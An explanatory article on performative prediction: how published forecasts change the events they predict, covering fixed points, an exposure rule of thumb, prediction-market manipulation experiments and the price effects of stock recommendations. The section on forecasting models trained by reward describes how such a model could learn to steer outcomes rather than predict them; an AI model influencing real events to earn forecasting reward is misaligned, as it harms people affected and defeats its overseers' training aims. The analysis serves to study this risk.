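# Which real-world forecasting questions a published AI forecast could influence

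## How can a forecast change the event it forecasts?

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, which careful forecasters usually state as a probability, such as a 20% chance of rain or a 70% chance that a bill becomes law. Publishing a forecast doesn't change the chance of rain, but it can change what people do, because some legislators, depositors, voters and drivers act differently after reading one. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls this influence "performativity". Its strength varies greatly from question to question. This variation matters in practice now that developers train AI systems to forecast and reward them for accuracy, since a system could in principle earn some of that reward by influencing the outcome.

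### Questions, markets and scores

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a fixed rule and date for deciding the answer. For example, "Will the two countries' presidents meet by June 30?" can qualify if the rule defines what counts as a meeting, but "Will relations between the two countries improve?" is too vague. Settling the question is called resolution, and the reading, report, price or ruling that settles it is called the resolution source.

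Many such questions come from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out, typically one dollar, if an event happens. People read the price as a probability because a contract trading at 20 cents means that traders as a group put the chance at roughly 20%. The price is also a published forecast, meaning a probability that people able to affect the outcome can read before the question resolves.

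The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) asked a language model a question from the prediction market Polymarket, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The model was allowed to use only information from before June 11, and it answered 0.20. The question resolved "no", so the score was (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. Had it resolved "yes", the same forecast would have scored (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, so 0.04 is a good result, though one question is very little evidence of skill.

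The Brier score is popular because it rewards honesty. Suppose the event's true probability is q and the forecaster reports p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The term q(1 − q) reflects luck, which the forecaster can't control. The term (p − q)² falls to zero only when p = q, so the best report is the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. But the algebra treats q as fixed. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work on such rules assumes that predictions do not influence the events they predict. If publishing p changes q, the forecaster can also affect the q(1 − q) term.

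### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives the example of inflation. People who read that prices will rise fast may hurry to spend their cash before it loses value, and the extra spending pushes prices up.

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. The app shows a small country road as the fastest way home, much of the crowd takes it, and the road clogs up until it is no longer the fastest.

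How a forecast changes an event depends largely on whether people want to do what others are doing. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". Drivers are hermits because each of them wants the road that the others avoid. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since it makes sense to withdraw if everyone else is about to.

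### Morgenstern's objection and the 1954 reply

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in sweeping terms that economic forecasts defeat themselves. He was criticizing the new business of economic forecasting, particularly the Harvard Economic Service, which tried to predict the course of the economy from three statistical curves. Some of his objections were about the difficulty of forecasting, and better data might have answered them. According to Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, Morgenstern thought economic data were too scarce and uneven for statistical inference, and the mechanisms behind the business cycle too irregular to support prediction.

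Morgenstern's other complaint would hold even for a forecaster with perfect data. In a passage quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), he wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure." An economist's prediction can affect what it predicts, unlike an astronomer's. Morgenstern compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes plans to get off early. But Moriarty foresees that too, and the guessing never ends. Morgenstern thought the problem gets worse with more than two people.

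This claim is too general, since reactions can also push an event towards its forecast, as in the inflation example. Even when reactions work against the forecast, a correct forecast can still exist. Suppose that without any forecast, the chance of a traffic jam on a certain bridge tomorrow morning is 80%, and that for every ten points of probability the forecaster publishes, enough drivers stay away to cut that chance by five points. If the forecaster publishes 80%, the true chance falls to 40%, and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster publishes 40% instead, fewer drivers stay away and the true chance is 60%. Publishing 60% gives 50%, and publishing 50% gives 55%. This is a chain like Morgenstern's, but its steps get smaller and approach a number a little above 53%. If the forecaster publishes that number from the start, the forecast will still be correct after drivers react to it. Such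 a forecast is called a fixed point.

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a public prediction could come true despite its own effects. They distinguished public predictions from private ones, which nobody else hears and which therefore change nothing. They concluded that a correct public prediction always exists if the outcome stays within bounds and depends on the prediction continuously, that is, without jumps. They made this argument in general form for prices, and Herbert Simon made it for election polls in the same year.

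Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a pencil puzzle. A square has the prediction along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along its diagonal. The solver puts a dot anywhere on the left edge and another anywhere on the right edge, then joins them without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The left dot is on or above the diagonal and the right dot is on or below it, so the line must meet the diagonal somewhere. Wherever they meet, the prediction equals the outcome it causes.

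The reply refutes the claim that correct public forecasts are impossible in principle, but it is much less help to a forecaster who has to publish a number today. Palacio-Vera notes that finding the right number requires knowledge of the whole system of reactions, including how far people believe the forecast. If the bridge forecaster overestimates that belief, and drivers react only half as strongly as assumed, publishing 53% leaves the true chance at about 67%, when the correct forecast would have been 64%. In some cases, there may be no correct number to find. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy.

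Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, points out that the 1954 papers proved that such forecasts exist without showing how to find them, and provides an efficient method for doing so. The forecaster publishes forecasts, watches the outcomes and adjusts, without needing to know how people react, and the remaining error shrinks as cases accumulate. This suits a school district that predicts graduation for thousands of pupils. It seems to help much less with a question that comes up only once, such as whether two governments will meet by June 30.

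### The response function

All of this fits into one piece of notation. The response function φ(p) is the true probability of an event written as a function of the published probability p. Chan proposes a simple version:

φ(p) = αp + (1 − α)q

Here q is the underlying probability, and α is the exposure, or how much the true probability moves per unit change in the published one. If q = 0.3 and α = 0.2, a published forecast of 0.8 raises the true probability to 0.2 × 0.8 + (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.40, and a forecast of 0 lowers it to 0.24.

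On the square with the diagonal, α = 0 gives a flat line at height q. The forecast has no effect, and a question with exposure close to zero is an insulated question. As α grows the line tilts upwards, and at α = 1 it lies along the diagonal, so that any forecast at all comes true. Chan considers only values of α from 0 to 1, which cover self-fulfilling forecasts. A negative α covers self-defeating ones: the line slopes downwards, as it does for the bridge, where α is −0.5. (With a negative α the formula makes sense only where it gives a value between 0 and 1.)

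The forecast p = q is always a fixed point, because φ(q) = αq + (1 − α)q = q. Unless α = 1, it is the only one, because φ(p) − p = (1 − α)(q − p), which is zero only at p = q. So in this simple model, an honest forecaster who knows q can publish it and be right, whatever the exposure.

That convenience comes from assuming that a forecast of exactly q leaves the probability at q, as if people reacted only to the difference between the forecast and what they would have expected anyway. In the bridge example, publishing the original 80% lowers the probability to 40%, so the formula fits only if q stands for the 53% at which the forecast equals the resulting probability. Chan also gives a curved response function in which forecasts near 0 or 1 pull the true probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win stay at home. With an underlying probability of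 0.9, publishing 0.9 lowers the true probability to about 0.64, and the fixed point is near 0.78.

If the response function jumps, there may be no fixed point. Suppose a rail company runs extra trains whenever the published probability of overcrowding reaches 50%, and the extra trains cut the chance of overcrowding from 70% to 20%. Any forecast below 50% then leaves the true chance at 70%, and any forecast of 50% or more lowers it to 20%, so no forecast is correct. The method in Perdomo handles such jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster publishes 49% on six days out of ten and 50% on the other four, overcrowding happens on half of all days, and the forecasts are very nearly correct on average. Each day's forecast is still badly off, so it is little help to someone deciding whether to travel that day.

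There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank, with depositors among the readers. If the newspaper publishes p, the true probability becomes φ(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). This equals p at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those forecasts is accurate once published. If the newspaper publishes 0.3, the true probability is about 0.25, and a forecaster who keeps revising to match will move down towards 0.1. If it publishes 0.75, the true probability is about 0.77, and the revisions move up towards 0.9. The value 0.6 is a tipping point between the two. The newspaper has no reason based on accuracy to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, because the expected Brier score is 0.09 at both, although the difference would matter a great deal to the bank and its customers.

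### Forecasters that learn from outcomes

Developers now train language models to forecast using outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards forecasts that score well once the outcome is known. In the version that Afifi and colleagues built from 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, the model receives a question, its resolution rules and a cutoff date. It searches the web and reads pages, while filters try to remove anything published after the cutoff, and then submits a probability p. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is the outcome. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used similar training to improve the Brier score of a mid-sized open model by 27%. The reward for a good score is the same whether the model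 predicted the outcome or influenced it. If forecasts can affect the outcomes used in training, the model may therefore learn to influence them.

A forecast cannot change the outcome of a historical question, because that outcome was settled before the model answered. When the model put the chance of a Trump–Iran meeting at 0.20, June 30 had already passed, so the exposure was zero even though the question concerned a decision that a few people could have changed. The outcome of a live question is settled only after the model answers, so a forecast could still affect it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on live questions in a daily cycle. At 20:00 the model forecasts events due to resolve the next day, and at 20:30 the next evening the system starts to collect outcomes and fill in the rewards. This cycle works without anyone reading the forecasts, and one of the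 sample questions concerns the next high temperature in Dallas, which no reader could change. But if forecasts on live questions are published to readers who can act on them, a model could acquire a steering incentive, which is the part of its expected reward that comes from changing the outcome instead of predicting it.

Many AI researchers know the worry that predictions can change the events they forecast from "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a 2019 short story by Abram Demski. In the story, a company builds a system to make the most accurate predictions it can, and its staff realise that the answers will shape events and that the system may end up favouring futures that are easy to predict. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* discusses the story alongside actual cases. The worry is older than the story. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2017 paper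 by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke on AI systems that only answer questions, and how to keep them from using their answers to influence the world.

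## What makes a question open to influence?

Nobody can measure the exposure of most questions directly, because each question resolves only once and we can't observe what would have happened if the forecaster had published a different number. We can still reason about what makes exposure large or small. For a published forecast to change an outcome, people who can affect that outcome must see and believe the forecast (audience reach), they must have time to act (lead time), and their actions must make a difference (outcome elasticity).

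### Reach, lead time and elasticity

Audience reach is the share of people able to affect the outcome who see the forecast and believe it. When television networks show the odds for a Senate primary every evening, many of its voters will know them, but few voters will know the odds for a county primary that only a few dozen traders follow. Only readers who can affect the outcome count, so if a judge alone decides whether a trial starts this month, a forecast with a million readers has no reach unless the judge is one of them.

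Lead time is the time readers have to act between a forecast's publication and the question's resolution. Suppose a water utility publishes a 70% chance that its reservoir will be less than a third full on September 1. If the forecast appears in May, households have all summer to water their lawns less, but if it appears on August 31, they can do almost nothing. How much lead time is enough depends on the action, since saving a reservoir takes months, while a speaker can say a forecasted word in a second.

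Outcome elasticity is how far the outcome's probability moves when those readers act. For example, a chief executive might read two forecasts an hour before a call with investors, one for whether she will say "blockchain" on the call and one for whether last quarter's revenue exceeded $1 billion. The reader and lead time are the same, but she can choose whether to say the word and can't change the revenue of a quarter that has ended. Elasticity also determines the sign of exposure, which is negative if she dislikes being predictable and avoids the word because the forecast gives it a high probability.

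### A rough rule

A simple way to combine the three is to multiply them:

exposure ≈ reach × lead time × elasticity

Lead time here is the fraction of their full response that readers have time to make. Elasticity is how much the outcome's probability would change per unit change in the published probability if everyone who mattered believed the forecast and had time to act. The inputs in this table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

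| Question | Reach | Lead time | Elasticity | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a chief executive say a certain word on a call? | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Will a certain candidate win a Senate race? | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0135 |
| Will a strong earthquake strike a certain region this month? | any | any | 0 | 0 |

For the chief executive, a reach of 0.5 means an even chance that she sees the forecast and takes it seriously. If she does, she has enough time to act and usually does what the forecast predicts. Overall, raising the published probability by 50 points would raise the true probability by 20 points. In the Senate race, the same change in the forecast would move the true probability by about 0.7 points. Many more people read that forecast, but most of them vote as they would have anyway, and the effects on the two candidates' supporters partly cancel out. For the earthquake question,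 reach and lead time don't matter because readers can't affect the fault.

This is a rough rule of thumb. It treats the three factors as independent, but a forecast with a long lead time also has longer to find readers. It counts all readers equally, although one large donor may matter more to a campaign than a thousand voters. It also produces a single slope, while some real response functions curve or jump, as with the bank run and the extra trains in the previous section. The rule is most reliable when one of the factors is close to zero, since exposure must then be close to zero too. It is also good enough to separate the chief executive's question from the Senate race, because their exposures differ by a factor of about 30. Even if the assumed elasticity of the Senate race is four times too low, the chief executive's question is still far more open to influence.

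### Performative power

Machine-learning researchers call a related concept performative power. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, attributes it to Moritz Hardt and colleagues and describes it as a measure of how much firms can affect people's behaviour. A firm with high performative power can use its predictive models to steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for it.

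Performative power is a property of a firm, which can act on its own predictions, while exposure is a property of a question. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank doesn't have to persuade anyone. A forecaster who only publishes depends on other people's decisions to affect the outcome, and can lose influence at each of the three steps.

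Such a forecaster's performative power could be measured as a question's exposure multiplied by the range of forecasts the forecaster could publish without readers dismissing them. If the exposure is 0.4 and the forecaster can publish anything from 30% to 70%, it controls 16 percentage points of the outcome's probability. If readers would dismiss any forecast more than five points from the market price, the range shrinks to ten points and the control to four.

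A question can be open to influence even if its outcome matters little. Fybish and Susnjak therefore propose that practitioners assess the strength of a prediction's influence separately from its impact. In the table, for example, almost nothing depends on whether a chief executive says a particular word, but a small shift in a close Senate race could affect an entire country.

### Why short horizons cut both ways

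For many outcomes, questions that resolve within minutes or days are less open to influence than questions that resolve in a year, because readers have less time to act. Nobody can pass a law, organise a strike or build a factory overnight.

However, a short horizon also leaves less time for other events to undo a forecast's influence. Suppose a forecast makes a company's board more inclined to approve a merger, and each week there is a 10% chance that some unrelated event, such as a lawsuit or a rival bid, settles the matter whatever the forecast said. On average, 90% of the forecast's effect remains if the question resolves after one week, but less than half a percent remains if it resolves after a year.

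The forecaster also finds out sooner on short questions whether its forecast influenced the outcome. Someone who forecasts one event a day gets 365 results a year, and the daily training cycle of FutureWorld, described in the previous section, returns rewards the evening after the forecast. On year-long questions, so much else happens before the reward arrives that a learner could hardly connect it to the effect of its own forecast. If a model can learn to steer outcomes at all, it would get the most practice on short questions.

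Which of these effects is stronger depends on how long it takes to act compared with the time left. A forecast could hardly influence the reservoir question on its last day. The chief executive's question stays open to influence until the call ends. Contracts on the price of Bitcoin five minutes from now are also open to influence, because a trader can act in seconds.

### Who reads market odds and AI forecasts?

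The reach of prediction markets in the United States grew quickly in 2026, mostly through news organisations. On September 30, CBS News announced that it would add live prices from Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, to its midterm election coverage (Sataua, 2026, *Most Americans oppose election betting*). Kalshi has similar deals with CNN and CNBC. Its partners also include Fox Corporation, while Polymarket's include Dow Jones and Substack (Yoon, 2026, *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*).

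Trading has grown even faster, but it is a poor guide to readership, because a viewer who sees the odds on television adds nothing to trading volume. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) put combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket at under $5 billion in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026. By July it was $53 billion, as Sataua reports, and sports drove most of that increase. Election trading fell from $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections to $2.7 billion on the 2026 elections, according to Radde's *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (2026), though midterms attract less interest than presidential races.

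Surveys come closer to measuring reach, but they disagree. The highest figure comes from a February 2026 poll by Echelon Insights for Paradigm (2026), an investment firm that has backed Kalshi. Of the 1,008 likely voters in its sample, 36% used prediction markets in some way: 19% only browsed the odds, 11% only bet and 6% did both. The sample was not random, and only 39% of respondents remembered hearing, seeing or reading anything about prediction markets in the past year, which is hard to reconcile with 36% using them. An Ipsos poll about two weeks later, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets*, found that 42% of Americans had never heard of these platforms and that 3% had used Kalshi in the past six months. Estimates of how many people have ever bet on prediction markets range from 7% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,506 adults, cited by Sataua, to 19% in a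 survey by Scripps News and Talker Research.

By Paradigm's count, a quarter of likely voters look at the odds for information. Others presumably see the odds on television without ever visiting a market. But reach counts only people who also believe the odds, so the 0.3 assumed for the Senate race is probably too high. Two sources give some evidence that the odds affect what people believe, though neither shows that anyone voted differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that voters and donors use the odds to judge how a candidate is doing, and a survey described by Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, found that the odds shift voters' views of which candidates are electable.

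There seem to be no comparable figures for AI forecasts. The closest is in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), which found that 8% of US adults were asking chatbots for information about the election. Most of that group wanted information about candidates or issues, which need not include a probability. AI forecasts appear in public, for example in tournaments for AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, but the audience there is mostly people who forecast as a hobby. For most questions, an AI forecast probably reaches far fewer people directly than the odds on CNN do.

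An AI forecast could still reach a large audience indirectly if someone trades on it and moves a price that television then shows. On Polymarket's global platform, 80% of the markets on the 2026 congressional elections had fewer than 100 wallets trading, according to an analysis by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective that Sataua cites. Yoon cites research finding that a bet of $3,500 could move 97% of midterm markets by five cents or more. One reader with a few thousand dollars may therefore be able to move the price in markets like these.

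### Do forecasts move other forecasts?

Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* divides the indirect route into two questions: whether a manipulator can meaningfully move a market's price, and whether the price then affects how voters behave. The best evidence on the first question comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), which reports a field experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade in a play currency. At the time, users could turn their winnings into donations to charity.

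Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. In one group they bought "yes" shares until the price rose by five percentage points, in another they bought "no" shares until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. The resulting ten-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Moving each price cost no more than about $2, because the experiment excluded markets that would have cost more.

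Prices recovered faster in markets with an above-median number of traders, where a third of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in other markets. An independent forecast of the same event also seems to make a price harder to shift. Where the same question appeared on Metaculus, 47% of the push disappeared, compared with 23% elsewhere, although that difference is only weakly significant.

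Three quarters of the push was still in place after a week, so a question that resolves within days would resolve before the market had corrected most of the error. Other markets correct errors much faster. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Colin Camerer, who placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within around 20 minutes. Horse races happen constantly, so bettors may largely agree on what the odds should be.

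The Manifold experiment does not show that traders believed the pushed prices. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader with belief π who sees a price p moves to a new belief, λp + (1 − λ)π, where λ measures how much traders learn from the price. If λ is 1, traders adopt the price as their own belief and the push never fades. But even when λ is 0 and traders learn nothing from the price, only about 40% of the push disappears in the basic simulation. Traders dislike risk and have limited money, so they stop betting before they have fully corrected the price. A price can therefore stay wrong without persuading any trader, and people who see it on television cannot tell whether traders believe it.

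A smaller follow-up covered 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points, at an average cost of about $16, and again found that part of the change lasted, though it seemed to fade faster. Neither experiment provides much evidence about large election markets. Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer in those markets, because it would cost other traders more to undo. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated an election market with one very rich, biased trader. The distortion was temporary, but it grew larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn.

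Changing a market's price also doesn't necessarily change the event it predicts. Only 46 of the 817 markets had resolved within 60 days. Their final prices differed by 8.6 points between the "yes" and "no" groups, with a margin of error of about 36 points either way, so we can't tell from these data whether any of the pushes affected what happened. Smart and colleagues describe the feedback from market prices to democratic processes as "empirically unresolved".

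### Why similar models act like one forecaster

Human forecasters can also copy AI models without any trading. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. By early 2023, the crowd's forecasts had moved towards those of three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), but mainly because the models' forecasts and the crowd's later forecasts were both closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier ones. After Spiro controlled for the actual outcome, a ten-point gap between the models and the crowd predicted a move of only 0.2 points towards the models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

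This is weak evidence that models don't influence crowds. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its margin of error includes moves of up to 0.7 points per ten-point gap. More importantly, nobody in the crowd could have read the models' answers, because Spiro collected them in 2025 and the second crowd forecast dates from only about two months after ChatGPT's launch. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model. Their Brier score on Spiro's larger set of 568 questions was 0.084, while the best of the three models scored 0.161. Less experienced people might defer much more, particularly to the stronger models of late 2026.

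On those 568 questions, the models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.77 on average. By the standard formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3). But the correlation overstates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Even two people who picked their forecasts at random between 0 and 1 would have errors correlated at 0.75 if half the questions resolved "yes". Better evidence of similarity is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

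Several AI forecasts have more combined influence when their errors are similar, because pushes in the same direction add up, while independent pushes partly cancel. Suppose three models each reach a different tenth of the people who could affect an outcome, and each model's forecast typically misses the true probability by ten points. If the errors are independent, the combined push is typically equivalent to that of one model with the same typical error reaching 17% of those people. If the errors are identical, the equivalent reach is 30%, and if their correlation is 0.77, it is about 28%. Readers who compare several similar models for safety would notice little disagreement, and might trust the shared answer more because of it. If most AI forecasts come from a few similar models, it therefore makes more sense to estimate their reach together than one model at a time.

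## Do published forecasts and recommendations move asset prices?

Forecasts of asset prices are more likely than most to change the outcomes they predict, because readers can usually trade within seconds and their trades directly affect the price. It is harder to determine how many investors believe a forecast, how far their trades move the price, and how long the effect lasts.

### Information, pressure and revaluation

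Suppose a well-known analyst recommends a share that costs $100, and the next morning it costs $103. The analyst may have found out something true about the company that the price now reflects (new information). The analyst's followers may have all bought at once and had to pay more because few owners wanted to sell (buying pressure). Or investors in general may have adopted the analyst's way of valuing the company (revaluation).

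Later price movements help distinguish these explanations. If buying pressure caused the rise, the price drifts back towards $100 once the followers have finished buying, because other investors sell at the inflated price. A rise caused by new information should last, and one caused by revaluation lasts as long as investors keep using the new method. A reversal is good evidence of buying pressure (or of a mistake that somebody corrected), but a lasting rise doesn't show whether the analyst was right or just widely believed.

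The difference matters for forecasting questions because it affects how long the price change lasts. If the analyst discovered strong sales that the company will report in three weeks anyway, the recommendation can change the answer to a question about tomorrow's closing price, but probably not to one about the price in two months. The effect of buying pressure also fades. Only revaluation could plausibly change the answer to a question that resolves years later.

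### Analysts and television stock pickers

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations from major US brokerage firms. Stock prices reacted strongly and immediately, although few of the recommendations coincided with public news or contained new facts. Prices then rose by another 2.4% on average over a short period after buy recommendations, and fell by another 9.1% over six months after sell recommendations.

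Buying and selling pressure would have produced a reversal, which suggests that the analysts' judgement had value and investors absorbed it slowly. But the long decline after sell recommendations could partly be the analysts' own doing, if fund managers spent months selling because of them. Prices alone can't show whether this happened. A later study, *Ratings Changes, Levels, and Analysts' Recommendations* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2010), also found continued gains after some upgrades. Shares upgraded by one level to "buy" or "strong buy" returned 0.02% a day more than expected, or about 0.4% over a month of trading. Upgrades that left a share at "hold" or "sell" had almost no such effect.

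Stock recommendations on television provide a cleaner case of buying pressure. In *Market Madness?*, Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009) studied 391 first-time buy recommendations that Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, made on the CNBC show *Mad Money* between November 2005 and June 2006. Because the show aired at 6 p.m., after the New York Stock Exchange had closed, they could compare each share's closing price with its opening price the next morning. On average, the recommended shares rose 3.38 percentage points more overnight than shares in similar companies. The difference was 6.69 points for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.67 points for the largest fifth.

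The timing suggests that the show itself raised prices, although Cramer might also have been picking companies that were already in the news. Nearly all of the after-hours rise came between 6 and 7 p.m., and prices did not react while Cramer was taping the show earlier in the day. The later price changes are also consistent with buying pressure. Among shares with no other news around the time of the show, the average gain shrank from 3.8% after one day to 1.1% after 50 trading days. Among shares with other news, it grew from 2.0% to 2.7%, as expected if that news was real information. The published version of *Market Madness?* describes the reversal as taking a few months and reports only weak effects from Cramer's sell recommendations.

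The study also measured reach better than most, using audience figures for each episode. On average, about 213,000 people watched the 6 p.m. showing. About 34,000 more high-income households in the audience raised the overnight effect by more than 0.8 percentage points, while the number of low-income households made no detectable difference. This supports counting only readers who can affect the outcome, in this case people with money to invest.

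Some traders evidently knew the prices were too high. Short selling, in which a trader borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, rose by about two thirds on the day after a recommendation. But the cost of borrowing the shares also rose, particularly for those whose prices had jumped most, and Engelberg and colleagues think this helps explain why the correction took so long.

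Social media recommendations have produced similar reversals. *Crypto influencer recommendations lead to losses* (Stone) describes a study of 36,000 tweets from 180 influencers about 1,600 crypto assets. Returns averaged 1.83% one day after a recommendation, and 3.86% for small tokens, but had turned into losses of 2.24% after ten days and 6.53% after 30. A fall this far below the starting price needs further explanation, such as influencers recommending tokens that had already risen too much. The pattern may not require a human recommender. In a dissertation on automated accounts that spread companies' earnings tweets, Chen (2026) found short-lived gains followed by reversals.

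### When traders adopt the forecaster's formula

The best-known candidate for revaluation is the Black-Scholes formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. It calculates what an option should cost. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Its value depends heavily on how much the share price moves, which is called volatility.

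The Black-Scholes formula did not fit option prices well at first, according to MacKenzie's *An Equation and its Worlds* (2003). Black and Scholes found only an approximate fit in the small New York options market, and the fit was initially even worse on the Chicago exchange that opened in 1973. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between the formula's prices and those in Chicago had become too small to matter economically. The poor early fit suggests that the formula did not simply describe how markets already worked.

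Part of the reason is that traders were using the formula. Black sold sheets of theoretical prices, which traders used to find options on the same share that were expensive or cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones and bought the cheap ones, which pushed both towards the prices on the sheets. The formula also helped make its assumptions more realistic. It assumes, for example, that traders can borrow freely to buy shares. US rules restricted such borrowing, but regulators exempted options dealers whose shareholdings stayed close to the amounts the formula gave.

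The formula's fit to option prices got worse again after the crash of October 19, 1987, which is MacKenzie's answer to the objection that the formula was right all along and traders gradually learned it. If share prices followed the random pattern the formula assumes, a fall that large would have had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since the crash, traders have priced options in a way that departs systematically from the formula, by more than a correction for the chance of crashes would explain. This is good evidence that the formula never simply gave the correct price, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier convergence came from the formula's use and how much from cheaper trading and better-organised markets. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), by MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, gives weight to both.

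Using a model can also make it less accurate. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, is named for cases where using a model creates market behaviour that contradicts it, much as a self-defeating forecast leads people to act in ways that make it wrong.

Black-Scholes directly affected the prices of options relative to one another and does not forecast share prices, so its lesson for AI forecasts is limited. A model that many traders use to value assets could shift prices for years, even if no single published forecast had much influence.

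### Recommendations from chatbots, and a scenario about AI

According to figures cited in notes from a talk at Princeton (2026), 57% of investors use AI for stock research. Around a third of those, or roughly a fifth of all investors, use it to make final decisions to buy or sell.

The most direct evidence on how investors' use of ChatGPT affects prices comes from ChatGPT outages. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 full outages that overlapped with US trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For 2,340 shares, it compares each five-minute interval during an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by individual investors fell by 5.6% during outages, so some of them were evidently relying on ChatGPT. Share prices also moved together less. The largest common pattern in price changes accounted for 11.4% of the variation during outages, compared with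 17.0% normally.

He interprets this as herding, in which ChatGPT gives many people similar answers and they make similar trades. When ChatGPT was available, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy selling by individual investors, then recovered over the next few days. This looks more like the effect of selling pressure than of new information. But the evidence that outages weaken this pattern is only marginally significant, and buying showed no comparable reversal. An outage also stops every use of ChatGPT at once, from summarising a company report to asking what to buy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of recommendations. Singapore Management University's account of a related study lists how investors use ChatGPT as a question for future research.

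Other evidence is mixed. In experiments modelled on classic studies of human investors, Hansen and Lee (2025) found that AI agents herded less than people do. This doesn't contradict He, because those experiments tested whether agents ignore their own information to copy others, while users of one chatbot can make the same trade without knowing about each other. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expect recent price trends to continue, although individual shares tend to reverse. An error like this would push many users in the same direction.

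Chatbots probably have a limited effect on share prices because of the stocks they recommend. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks, research finds* (2026) describes research in which several models mostly chose large technology companies, and their picks received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average firm. Shares in these companies are the hardest to move, as the 0.67% effect for Cramer's largest companies suggests. Nobody seems to have measured how a single AI recommendation affects a share's price, the way Engelberg and colleagues did for recommendations on *Mad Money*.

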